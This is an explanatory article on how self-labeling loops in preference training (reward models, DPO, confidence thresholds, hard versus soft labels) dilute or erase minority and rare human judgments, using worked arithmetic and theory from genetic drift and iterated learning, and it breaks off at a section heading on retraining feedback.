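# Whose preferences survive when a model's own labels expand a small set of human judgments

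## How a model's own labels expand a small set of human judgments

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged to be better. After general pretraining, developers use these data to train language models to give answers that are more helpful, safer or better in tone, qualities that nobody can define with an exact rule. Human judgments cost money and take time, so many developers collect a small number, train a model on them, and have that model label a much larger pool of comparisons that no person has judged, sometimes over several rounds. But people disagree about what makes a good answer, and some kinds of question are so rare that a small collection includes few or none of them. It is an open question whether the model's labels preserve these less common judgments, and how much that depends on which judgments the developer happened to collect first.

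### Comparisons, reward models and DPO

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain A or B before training. The annotator judges only which response is better, so the winning response may not be correct or even good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because instructions, time pressure and cultural assumptions influence annotators, and two reasonable people may choose differently.

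A reward model turns these choices into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r, and developers usually fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training such a model as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

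Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two reward scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, which gives B a 30% probability of being preferred. A reward model can therefore represent a split of opinion as a probability, but it cannot record that the same 30 people might also side together on a hundred other questions.

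The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards, with a penalty, scaled by a parameter β, for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the version before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt, so training can work directly on the comparisons.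 Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and takes larger steps on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The resulting language model also serves as a reward model, so it can label new comparisons.

### The loop

The general procedure runs as follows.

1. People label a small set of comparisons, the seed set.
2. The developer trains a model on the seed set. This model becomes the labeler.
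3. The labeler predicts an answer for each comparison in a large unlabeled pool. A prediction that goes on to serve as training data is a pseudo-label.
4. The developer keeps some of the pseudo-labels, most often those whose predicted probability passes a confidence threshold.
5. The developer retrains the model on the kept pseudo-labels, usually together with the seed set.
6. The retrained model takes over as labeler, and the next round begins at step 3.

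Several choices in this loop can affect minority views. One is whether to use hard labels, which record only the more probable answer, or soft labels, which keep the probability of each answer. Another is whether to keep the seed set in the training data every round, called anchoring here, or let it drop out. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a common version for preference data. They use hard labels and a threshold of 0.8, and they rebuild the training set from the seed set each round, so an old pseudo-label survives only if the new labeler assigns it again. They use the threshold because, they argue, a model retrained on all of its own predictions would perform exactly as it did before.

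The model that labels the data can be different from the one being trained. In one setup from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weaker model learns from 34,000 human comparisons, a fifth of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and labels the other four fifths for a stronger model. In AI feedback, a general-purpose language model judges responses using only written instructions. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, treat this as the special case where the seed set of human judgments is empty. The preferences that spread through the data then come from the judging model's earlier training.

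The main reason to use a model's labels is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment by a leading model costs under one cent. For 100,000 comparisons, that is at least $100,000 against less than $1,000. Human labeling is also slow, and *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists substantial disagreement between annotators as a further drawback. To an engineer, then, the variety of human opinion can look like a defect in the data. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

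### From pattern detectors to preferences

Self-labeling, called self-training in the technical literature, is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern in noise. When a teacher marks its answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder showed that if the machine's own output replaces the teacher, the machine no longer reaches that optimum, but in practical cases it performs almost as well.

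*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used a loop much like the modern one to tell apart two senses of a word. The word "plant" occurred 7,538 times in a large body of text. Two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", marked 82 of these occurrences as living things and 106 as factories, leaving 98% unlabeled. A classifier trained on those few examples found new telltale words, labeled the cases that passed a threshold, and was retrained. Its final accuracy was 97.1%.

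For the word "sake", however, the loop got only 59.6% of cases right when it started from two seed words, compared with 95.8% when it started from the words of a dictionary definition. The first run did worse than always guessing the more common sense, which would have been right 82.8% of the time. This is an early case of path dependence, where the final result depends on the starting set and later rounds do not correct it. The evidence is only one word with 407 occurrences, and Yarowsky found the process mostly self-correcting, because an example whose probability fell below the threshold went back to the unlabeled pool. Some strong cues could still become entrenched for the wrong sense, and he randomly varied the threshold partly to dislodge them.

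Repeated pseudo-labeling above a threshold was the standard form of self-training by the time Amini, Feofanov and colleagues surveyed the field in *Self-Training* (2022). *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to preference comparisons between the movements of simulated robots, with thresholds of 0.99 or higher. On one manipulation task, a few hundred comparisons produced nearly 100% success with pseudo-labels and about 50% without them. Later work on language models includes *West-of-N* and *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025). The second paper's training schedule gradually shifts emphasis from the human-labeled comparisons to the unlabeled data.

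The older tasks each had a single right answer. The pattern is present or absent, and "plant" means either a factory or an organism. Park and colleagues used a scripted teacher that followed one fixed reward function, so their labels contained no disagreement between annotators. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how a model's own labels will expand a seed set whose labelers wanted different things.

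### Minority judgments, rare judgments and errors

A minority judgment is the less common answer to a comparison on which people disagree. For example, four annotators in five may like a thorough answer to a cooking question, while the fifth wants three lines and no introduction. A rare judgment is one on a subject that few comparisons cover. Everyone who knows how a small religious community prepares for a burial may agree on the better response to a question about it, yet a seed set of many thousands of comparisons might contain only one such question. A labeling error occurs when an annotator means to press A but presses B, and nobody loses anything if it disappears.

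In a dataset with one label per comparison, all three can look like a lone entry that differs from what one would predict from the rest of the data. More labels help to tell them apart. A second try by the same annotator would expose most misclicks. Other annotators' answers to the cooking question would show that a steady fraction likes brevity. Neither helps much with the burial question, which needs more comparisons of the same kind, labeled by people who know the subject. The categories can also overlap, since members of the small community may disagree with each other.

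Error accounts for a modest part of the disagreement that researchers have examined. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work on two preference datasets, where more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They also distinguish disagreement from ties, where annotators are all indifferent between the two responses. It is harder to tell whether an individual vote is an error. In an example they cite from a different task, 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, and 82 gave one answer, 17 a second and 1 a third. The 17 presumably read the sentence differently. The single vote could be a slip or an unusual reading, and the count doesn't show which. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, though Xu and colleagues say that it does not fully solve the problem.

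The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the formula can be read as a model of a noisy or unreliable annotator, in which people imperfectly report one underlying reward. On that reading, if 30 of 100 votes go to B, those 30 votes are mistakes. The fitted reward gap is the same if 30 people firmly prefer B. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data are high in noise and low in bias, and AI data the reverse, also needs caution, because part of what an engineer measures as noise may be somebody's settled preference.

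### Preserved, diluted or erased

A judgment is preserved if the final labeler gives it at least its share in the seed set, diluted if the labeler gives it a smaller share, and erased if the labeler gives it none. If a fifth of the seed judgments on cooking questions favor the short answer, a final labeler that picks the short answer for a twentieth of such questions has diluted that preference. A rare judgment's share should be measured within its own kind of comparison. Burial questions may make up a tiny part of the data before and after expansion, but the judgments on them are preserved if the labeler still answers them as the informed annotators did. The result can also depend on whether it is measured from the labeler's probabilities or its hard labels. A labeler that gives the minority answer a 20% probability on every question will never choose it when issuing hard labels.

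To measure any of this, a researcher needs three kinds of record that developers seldom publish together:

- **Annotator identities**, or at least a code for each person, to show whether the same people keep landing in the minority. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets carry either one annotator's label or a single consensus label. One dataset, HelpSteer2, first appeared with average scores only and later with the individual annotations.
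- **Held-out human labels by group**, meaning judgments that never enter training and that one can sort by who made them. Without them a high overall accuracy can hide a collapse in one group.
- **The labels after each round.** Comparing only the first and last model shows that a judgment disappeared without showing when, or whether it was on its way back.

Researchers could use such records to compute the two measures that Xu and colleagues propose for future work. Pluralism fidelity is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of human answers. Minority regret is how much worse a minority group fares than it would with a model fitted to its own preferences.

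### Where a judgment can be lost

Some judgments are lost before a model labels anything. The seed set may include no one who holds them, or no question that would bring them out. Where several annotators did answer, a majority vote can remove the minority view before training starts. Pace and colleagues build this step into the accuracy guarantee they prove for their method, which assumes one true preference function and a seed set that records only the answer with a probability above one half. "Correct" then means agreement with that answer, and even careful pseudo-labeling can't recover the other one.

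The loop itself is the second place where people's preferences can be lost. Hard labels discard the less probable answer, and a confidence threshold tends to discard comparisons on which opinion is closely divided. Retraining then treats the remaining labels as if people had given them. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), on image generators, notes that a biased labeler's errors are systematic rather than random, so simply mixing human labels with pseudo-labels can pull a model toward the labeler's preferences and away from people's. According to Frankel and colleagues, counting every example equally makes the mixture biased unless the pseudo-labels are perfect. With four pseudo-labels for every human label, equal counting gives the human labels a fifth of the weight. The bias could, in principle, favor a minority view.

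A judgment may also survive labeling but disappear when a developer optimizes a language model on the resulting labels. Suppose the split is again 70 to 30 and the reference model produces only A and B, equally often. By the formula behind DPO, the optimized model also answers A 70% of the time and B 30% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds of 7 to 3 are raised to the tenth power, and B appears about once in 4,800 responses. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty that β scales as a guard against this collapse onto single high-reward answers. They also argue that some collapse is desirable, because a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. That argument is convincing for factual errors but much weaker for preferences like that of the reader who wanted three lines about dinner.

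## The arithmetic of one round of self-labeling

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 human judgments on one kind of comparison, such as whether a thorough answer (A) or a brief one (B) is better for a cooking question. Seven hundred people choose A and 300 choose B. Another 19,000 comparisons of the same kind have no labels, and people would also split 70 to 30 on those. The developer trains a labeler on the 1,000 judgments, uses it to label the other 19,000 comparisons, and retrains the model on all 20,000 examples with equal weight.

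What happens to B depends on the labeling rule. The arithmetic is simple if nothing in the text of a comparison reveals which answer a particular person would choose and each model fits its training data exactly. The percentages below are derived from these assumptions, which real data and models only approximate, and are not findings about any deployed system.

### Hard labels

The labeler cannot distinguish between these comparisons, so it gives A a probability of 70% every time. All 19,000 hard labels are therefore A. The training set now has 19,700 labels for A and the original 300 for B. B's share has fallen from 30% to 1.5%, and the reward gap that best fits the data has grown from 0.85 to about 4.2.

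A larger minority shrinks by the same proportion. If 490 of the 1,000 people had chosen B, its share would fall from 49% to 2.45%. In general, B's final share is its share of the seed set multiplied by the seed set's share of the training data, which is 5% here. A developer can reduce this loss by giving human labels more weight. If they count for half of the training signal, a 30% share for B falls to 15%. The schedule in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* lets that weight fall as low as the human labels' share of the data, again 5%, so a long enough training run would bring B back down to about 1.5%.

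More pseudo-labels don't help, because each one leaves out B in the same way. With 190,000 unlabeled comparisons instead of 19,000, B would end at 0.16%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a related theorem about labels that a model makes by majority vote over its own answers. One term in the theorem's error bound measures the mismatch between the pseudo-labels and people's true preferences, and it doesn't necessarily shrink with more examples.

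The round cuts the model's stated probability for B to a twentieth of what it was, but an accuracy score would not show this change. The model picks A on every comparison before and after the round, and it agrees with 70% of people both times. In that sense, He and colleagues are right that unfiltered pseudo-labels leave performance unchanged.

### Soft labels

With soft labels, each of the 19,000 comparisons enters the training set as 70% A and 30% B. That adds the equivalent of 13,300 labels for A and 5,700 for B. With the seed set, the totals are 14,000 and 6,000, so B still has 30%. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the labels, so the retrained model also predicts 70 to 30 and has learned nothing new about this kind of comparison either.

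The developer could also get this result with labels that each name a single answer, drawn at random in proportion to the labeler's probabilities. About 5,700 of the 19,000 would then be B, give or take about 60. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on labels drawn this way has the same objective, on average, as training on soft labels. They also compared the methods on 10,000 photographs that many people had classified. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was about 0.019 for both soft and sampled labels, against 0.070 for majority-vote labels. So the damage comes from always choosing the more probable answer, and single-answer labels are harmless if drawn in the right proportion. The labels have to be redrawn during training, though. Results got steadily worse when the same sampled labels were kept for 5, 10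 or 50 passes through the data, and a developer who writes sampled labels into a dataset once would keep them for every pass.

Other evidence favors soft labels where people disagree. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on three such datasets, covering sentence pairs, politeness and ambiguous images. Compared with majority-vote labels, soft labels reduced the distance between the model's probabilities and the human split by 13% to 32%. Accuracy rose on one dataset and was statistically unchanged on the other two. Soft labels may be harder to use for reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried using annotator agreement as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry formula and concluded that such labels can be difficult to use effectively.

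All of these experiments computed soft labels by counting human votes. In self-labeling, a model produces the soft labels, so they preserve B only if the model's 70% is correct.

### A confidence threshold

Now suppose that only half of the comparisons are contested. The seed set has 500 judgments on the cooking dispute, split 350 to 150, and 500 on questions where everyone agrees. The pool has 9,500 comparisons of each kind. A calibrated labeler assigns the majority's answer a probability of 70% on the contested comparisons and nearly 100% on the others. The developer uses hard labels but discards any with a predicted probability below 80%.

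All 9,500 contested comparisons in the pool then drop out. The new training set has 10,500 examples: the 1,000 seed judgments and 9,500 pseudo-labels on questions nobody disputes. B still has 150 of the 500 contested labels, or 30%, so the threshold has preserved the minority's share within contested comparisons. But contested comparisons have fallen from 50% of the training data to 4.8%.

That matters only to the extent that the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of comparison. A model that handled them separately would still predict 70 to 30 on the cooking questions. In practice the parameters are shared, and the undisputed questions now update them about twenty times as often as the disputed ones do. If the undisputed questions happen to favor longer answers, the model may learn to favor longer answers on the disputed questions too. The threshold also gives the model no new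 evidence about the dispute.

### An overconfident labeler

If the labeler predicts 85% for A on the contested comparisons when the true figure is 70%, all of them pass the threshold and are labeled A. B's share falls to 1.5% (150 of 10,000 contested labels), the same as with no threshold. Soft labels preserve more of B's share but still lose about half of it. The table shows B's share of the contested labels after one round for labelers of varying confidence. The true split is 70 to 30 in every row.

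| Labeler's probability for A | Soft labels | Hard labels | Hard labels, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.5% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 85% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 6.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

An underconfident labeler with soft labels would therefore give B more than its share. This could happen in practice. He and colleagues found that one of their reward models was underconfident at first and became better calibrated after three rounds.

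Calibration over a whole dataset isn't enough to protect B, however. A labeler might predict 85% for A on every comparison, when everyone prefers A in half of them and 70% of people prefer it in the other half. Across the dataset, people choose A 85% of the time, so the labeler is perfectly calibrated. Yet it is overconfident on every contested comparison, and all of them pass the threshold. The labeler has to be calibrated on the contested comparisons themselves, which a developer can check only by knowing which ones they are.

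Reward models do seem to have this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained one on the majority labels from a dataset with four annotators per comparison. Its average confidence was 0.786 on pairs where the annotators agreed, 0.798 where they diverged, and 0.820 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A threshold of 0.8 would do little to filter out such strong disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, the averages fell to between 0.66 and 0.69, but confidence still didn't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. These are averages over fewer than 200 test pairs in each category, so they don't show how many pairs would have passed the threshold.

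Language models acting as judges have a similar weakness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that they are overconfident when their confidence is measured by the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. Using this measure, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found average calibration gaps of 13 and 21 percentage points for two small models, so the 15-point error in the example is realistic in size. However, the reference population in that study was another language model answering under many personas, not a group of people.

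### Recognizable and unrecognizable minorities

So far, nothing in a comparison has shown which answer the person wanted. Suppose instead that the 300 people who chose B had all written "keep it short" in their prompts, and the other 700 had not. The labeler now learns two rules, each with near certainty. If 30% of the prompts in the pool contain the same request, hard labels give B 5,700 of the 19,000 comparisons, and its final share is 30%. A threshold does no harm, because no prediction is near it. The seed votes are still split 700 to 300, but B's final share is twenty times what hard labels gave it before.

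Often only part of a minority will be recognizable. If 100 of the 300 ask for brevity and the other 200 prefer it without asking, hard labels leave B with 11% overall, nearly all of it from the people who asked. Among the comparisons without a request, B falls from 22% to 1.1%.

A clue also has to be strong enough to change the label. People who mention that they are cooking for small children might choose B 45% of the time, well above average. A good labeler would detect the difference but still give A as its hard label.

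*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input, usually the annotator's identity. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from customers who are mostly well off. Most of them don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant. If 20% of the customers wanted the information, one round of hard labels at the ratio used here would reduce their share of the labels to 1%. If a student mentions money worries in the prompt, the context is no longer hidden, and the labeler has a chance of getting the answer right.

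Developers can also give the reward model the user's identity directly. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that takes the user as an input, so one response can receive a favorable pseudo-label for one person and an unfavorable one for another. The method discards responses when its prediction of that person's view is too uncertain. Adding these pseudo-labels to the human labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for users in the original training data, and by at most 0.6 points for new users. Those figures are averages over users, so people with unusual tastes may have gained more or less. The method also needs some judgments from every person it serves, and the main experiments used between 9 and 50 comparisons for each new user.

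Without identities, a developer can't even establish that there is a minority. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous choices between two answers. A split of 70 to 30 could come from at least three different populations:

- Everyone has the same mild preference, and each person picks A 70% of the time.
- Seventy percent of people always pick A and 30% always pick B.
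- Forty percent always pick A, and the rest have no preference and choose at random.

The labels look the same in all three cases, so no test on them can tell two of these populations apart better than chance, however many labels the developer collects. But the right treatment differs, because averaging away B does little harm in the first population and discards the preferences of 30% of people in the second.

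Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time in all three populations, so asking the same person twice would help tell the populations apart. One annotator answering the same question twice gives different answers 42% of the time in the first population, never in the second, and 30% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures the stable part of the disagreement. The stability of people's answers in real preference data has to be measured.

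### When discarding uncertain labels is right

The argument for a threshold is that uncertain labels are more often wrong. *SoftMatch* (2023) notes that a higher threshold gives more accurate pseudo-labels but fewer of them. Suppose every comparison has one correct answer, and the labeler is right on 70% of the hard half of the pool and 95% of the easy half. If the developer keeps everything, 3,325 of the 19,000 pseudo-labels are wrong, or 17.5%. If the developer discards the hard half, the error rate falls to 5%. Some data is then missing, but a better labeler may recover it in a later round.

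Hard labels also look better on this assumption. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that a model trained on noisy labels can improve by retraining on its own hard predictions. Intuitively, this works when the two classes are well separated. In one illustration, accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%. If the 300 votes for B were mistakes, cutting them to 1.5% of the data would be what the developer wanted.

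The argument fails when the uncertainty comes from people who want different things. The 2,850 "errors" on the hard half are then comparisons where the person asked would have chosen B, so discarding them doesn't correct any mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* justifies its threshold with a theorem that assumes winning responses earn higher rewards on average than losing ones, with limited spread. Under those assumptions, some cutoff very probably separates all the winners in the seed set from all the losers. But if the seed set contains votes for both sides of the same pair, each response in that pair wins some comparisons and loses others, so no cutoff can separate the winners from the losers.

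Rare judgments need a different check, because the labeler may be uncertain only for lack of examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 seed judgments concern the burial customs of a small community, as do 190 of the 19,000 comparisons in the pool. A labeler that has learned a little from the ten examples may predict the right answers with 70% confidence, and the threshold then discards all 190 good labels. An overconfident labeler may treat the questions as ordinary ones and give all 190 the common answer, so that the informed judgment has only the 10 seed labels, or 5% of the 200 on the subject. *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* (Zhang, Luo and Li, 2024) describes both failures in software that identifies military targets in radar images, where the rare classes are vehicles and ships with few pictures. The labeler could in principle recognize burial questions from their wording,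 but ten examples may be too few for it to learn what the wording implies.

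## Theory of repeated rounds and dependence on the first sample

A seed set may contain ten burial questions, two or none, partly by luck, and every later round builds on that set. Random error in the labels, the labeler's prior leanings, and feedback when a model trains on its own output can then change how common a judgment is. These three effects and the luck of the first sample differ greatly in size and speed. Much of the theory comes from genetics and from research on how languages change, where each generation also learns from a sample of the last one's behavior.

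### Chance in the seed set

If a type of judgment makes up a share p of all the judgments a developer could collect, the chance that n independently drawn labels include no example of it is (1 − p)^n. For a type with a 1% share, that chance is 37% with 100 labels and 5% with 300. For a type with a 0.1% share, it is 37% with 1,000 labels and 5% with 3,000.

Labels are rarely independent, because one annotator usually supplies many of them. If ten people label 300 comparisons, the developer has sampled only ten people. An opinion that one person in a hundred holds then has a 90% chance of being missing from the sample.

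Chance can also reverse a close majority. If people split 55 to 45 in favor of A and the developer collects 100 labels, about 13% of seed sets will have a majority for B, and another 5% will have a tie. With 1,000 labels, the risk of a wrong majority drops below 0.1%. But a preference dataset covers many subjects. With twenty subjects split this closely and 100 labels on each, the chance that at least one has the wrong majority is 94%.

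Hard labels then make the mistake permanent. Suppose the labeler labels 1,900 more comparisons of the same kind, none of which contains a clue to the individual's preference. Every pseudo-label matches the seed set's majority, so A makes up 97.65% of the training data if the seed set favors A by 53 to 47, but 2.35% if it favors B by the same margin. Changing six of the 100 people's answers therefore changes A's share by 95 percentage points. A second round doesn't correct this, because the retrained labeler favors the same answer more strongly and issues the same labels again.

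This is the clearest theoretical case of path dependence, and it depends on the labeling rule. A calibrated labeler with soft labels would keep A at 47%, so the 8-point shortfall would not grow. A confidence threshold of 80% would discard all 1,900 pseudo-labels. *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (2023) describes the general danger that self-training relies heavily on the first model's fit, so a poor first model can spread its errors through the whole process.

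In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that when a language model repeatedly scores its own responses by how probable it finds them, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to conflict with lasting dependence on the first sample. However, they define a poor start as low confidence in the most probable response, and a response can be the most probable by accident.

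If the reward and the penalty for moving away from the previous model have equal weight, and each round reaches its optimum, then each round squares the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 grow to 878 to 1 in three rounds. A lead of 53 to 47 takes six rounds to pass 2,000 to 1, so a smaller first lead slows the process but doesn't change which response wins.

### Random drift

Suppose the labeler draws each label at random from its probabilities, so that a view with 30% probability gets about 30% of the labels. Each new model learns only from the N labels that the last one drew. B's share will be slightly above or below 30% after the first round, and the next round starts from that share. Averaged over many runs, the share stays at 30%, but in any single run it drifts randomly, and if it reaches zero it stays there.

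Biologists call this genetic drift, and their standard description of it is the Wright-Fisher model. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies it to models that learn from the output of earlier models. He measures diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, which is 42% for a split of 70 to 30. After t rounds, the expected diversity is

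H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/N)^t

With 1,000 labels per round, three rounds reduce diversity by 0.3%, and halving it takes 693 rounds. B's share after three rounds would typically be within 2.5 points of where it started. So if a view falls from 30% to a few percent in three rounds of that size, drift alone cannot be the reason.

Drift is faster for rare subjects because the relevant N is the number of labels on that subject. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) make the same point about rare words, whose competing forms vary more by chance because learners hear fewer examples of them. If only ten of the 1,000 labels concern burial customs, the diversity of judgments about those customs falls by 10% per round and by 27% over three rounds. A judgment with a single remaining label has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round, however many labels there are.

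*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) reviews models of this kind in which speakers copy words at random from what they have heard. If no new variation enters, every variant but one eventually dies out. Since B's average share stays at 30%, it must survive in 30% of runs. Drift therefore eliminates disagreement without systematically favoring the majority. Blythe classifies copying as selection rather than drift when a variant's chance of use is a nonlinear function of its frequency. By that standard, using hard labels is extreme selection against B.

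Trained networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, two kinds of sequence-generating network assigned some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of diversity. An image-generating network instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained only on its own images, it went from thirty kinds of output to one within fifteen generations. A developer would have to measure which tendency a given reward model has.

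Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, built a learner that adds such a leaning to drift. It sees N examples, x of which are B, and estimates B's share as

(x + α/2) / (N + α)

α works like a count of imaginary examples, split evenly between the two answers. Reali and Griffiths showed that a chain of these learners is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model with mutation, and *Words as alleles* uses this result to explain why rare words die out faster. In Blythe's account of their model, the imaginary examples set the mutation rate. If B vanishes, they give it a small chance of returning, about 0.1% per label when α is 2 and N is 1,000, so both answers can coexist indefinitely.

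They also pull B toward 50%. With α at 10 and N at 100, a 30% share rises to an average of 35% in three rounds. With α at 2 and N at 1,000, the pull is negligible over the same period. The pull comes from the learner's prior, not from people's choices.

### Convergence to the learner's prior

Statisticians call those initial assumptions a prior. A labeler's prior includes everything in its earlier training that makes some conclusions about people's preferences easier to reach than others. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) examines what happens to a prior over many generations. In its model, all learners start with the same prior. Each learner receives data from the previous one, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability, and uses it to generate data for the next learner.

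They proved that a learner's probability of holding a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. The first data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every round, so the effect of the seed set disappears in a long enough chain, which is the opposite of path dependence.

Their example uses two languages, but it works equally well for two theories about what people prefer. Suppose a labeler initially assigns a 60% probability to the theory that people like thorough answers and 40% to the theory that they like brief ones. The two theories predict the same choice on half of all comparisons, each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each round passes on one labeled comparison. Even if the chain starts with the brief theory, the probability of the thorough theory reaches 56% after three rounds and then settles at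 60%.

The outcome is more lopsided if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the thorough theory then prevails about 95% of the time, a figure specific to the amount of noise and overlap in the example. The result is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a 51% leaning has as much effect as a 90% one. This is worrying for self-labeling because ordinary neural network training also searches for one best set of parameters, and Griffiths and Kalish note that it can be interpreted as this kind of learning.

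The theorem doesn't hold if the two theories never predict the same choice and the labels contain no errors. In that case the chain can't move from one theory to the other, so it stays at the first one permanently. Hard labels have a similar effect in practice because they remove most of the randomness that could lead to a different result in a later model.

How fast the seed set loses influence depends on how much data each round passes on. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, derived an upper limit on the chance of switching hypotheses in a single round. If the hypotheses are "70% of people prefer A" and "30% of people prefer A", with equal priors, the limit is 22% per round with ten labels and under 0.02% with 100. If they are 55% and 45%, it is 30% with 100 labels and 0.3% with 1,000. An ideal Bayesian labeler with thousands of labels per round would therefore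 barely move toward its prior in three rounds, except on very close questions or rare subjects.

Real language models may give their priors more weight than that. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains in which GPT-4 repeatedly estimated a coin's bias from ten flips generated from its previous estimate. Within 12 rounds, most estimates had moved close to 0 or 1. A labeler with the same tendency would push a split of opinion toward unanimity even if it drew its labels at random. But GPT-4's parameters stayed fixed, so this wasn't a test of retraining. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies prior biases if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. The retrained models in that paper's own work changed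 less regularly, and some of the changes reversed direction.

Using several labelers with different leanings may not solve the problem. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes an "extremists win" result from earlier modeling, in which a chain of learners with different biases came to express the stronger ones.

### What anchoring changes

Chazelle and Wang proposed stopping the forgetting by giving each learner slightly more data than the last. The amount only has to grow with the logarithm of the round number. For the 70% and 30% hypotheses, with equal priors and a 5% tolerance for failure, their formula requires 110 labels in the first round, 167 in the tenth and 225 in the hundredth. With at least 95% probability, the original hypothesis then survives every round, however long the chain.

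With anchoring, every learner sees the seed set as well as the previous learner's labels, so the seed set and the prior together act as a new prior. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem then implies that the chain converges to the beliefs a single learner would form from the seed set alone. The seed set now keeps its influence, but in this model the extra rounds don't correct its errors, such as 27% for B when the true figure is 30%.

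Collecting new human labels every round can correct such errors. Gilestro calculated how many it takes to counter drift and found that the effect depends on their number rather than their share of the training data. With m new human labels per round, and many more model labels, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level among people. One human label per round preserves two thirds of that diversity, and ten preserve 95%.

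These numbers are misleadingly small for rare judgments. A judgment with a 0.01% share has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000 human labels. It also matters which topics the labels cover. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items divided into ten topics, real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7%. For the burial questions, a few labels on burial customs would preserve more rare judgments than many labels on everything else.

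The rule about numbers also assumes that the model draws its labels at random. Suppose each round has ten human labels and 990 pseudo-labels. If the pseudo-labels are random draws, about 95% of the diversity survives. If they are hard labels, B gets 30% of the human labels and none of the pseudo-labels, so its final share is 0.3%. Random errors partly cancel out, so a small amount of human data in each round is enough to contain them. Hard labels err in the same direction every time, so the result depends heavily on the share of human data.

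### Feedback through retraining

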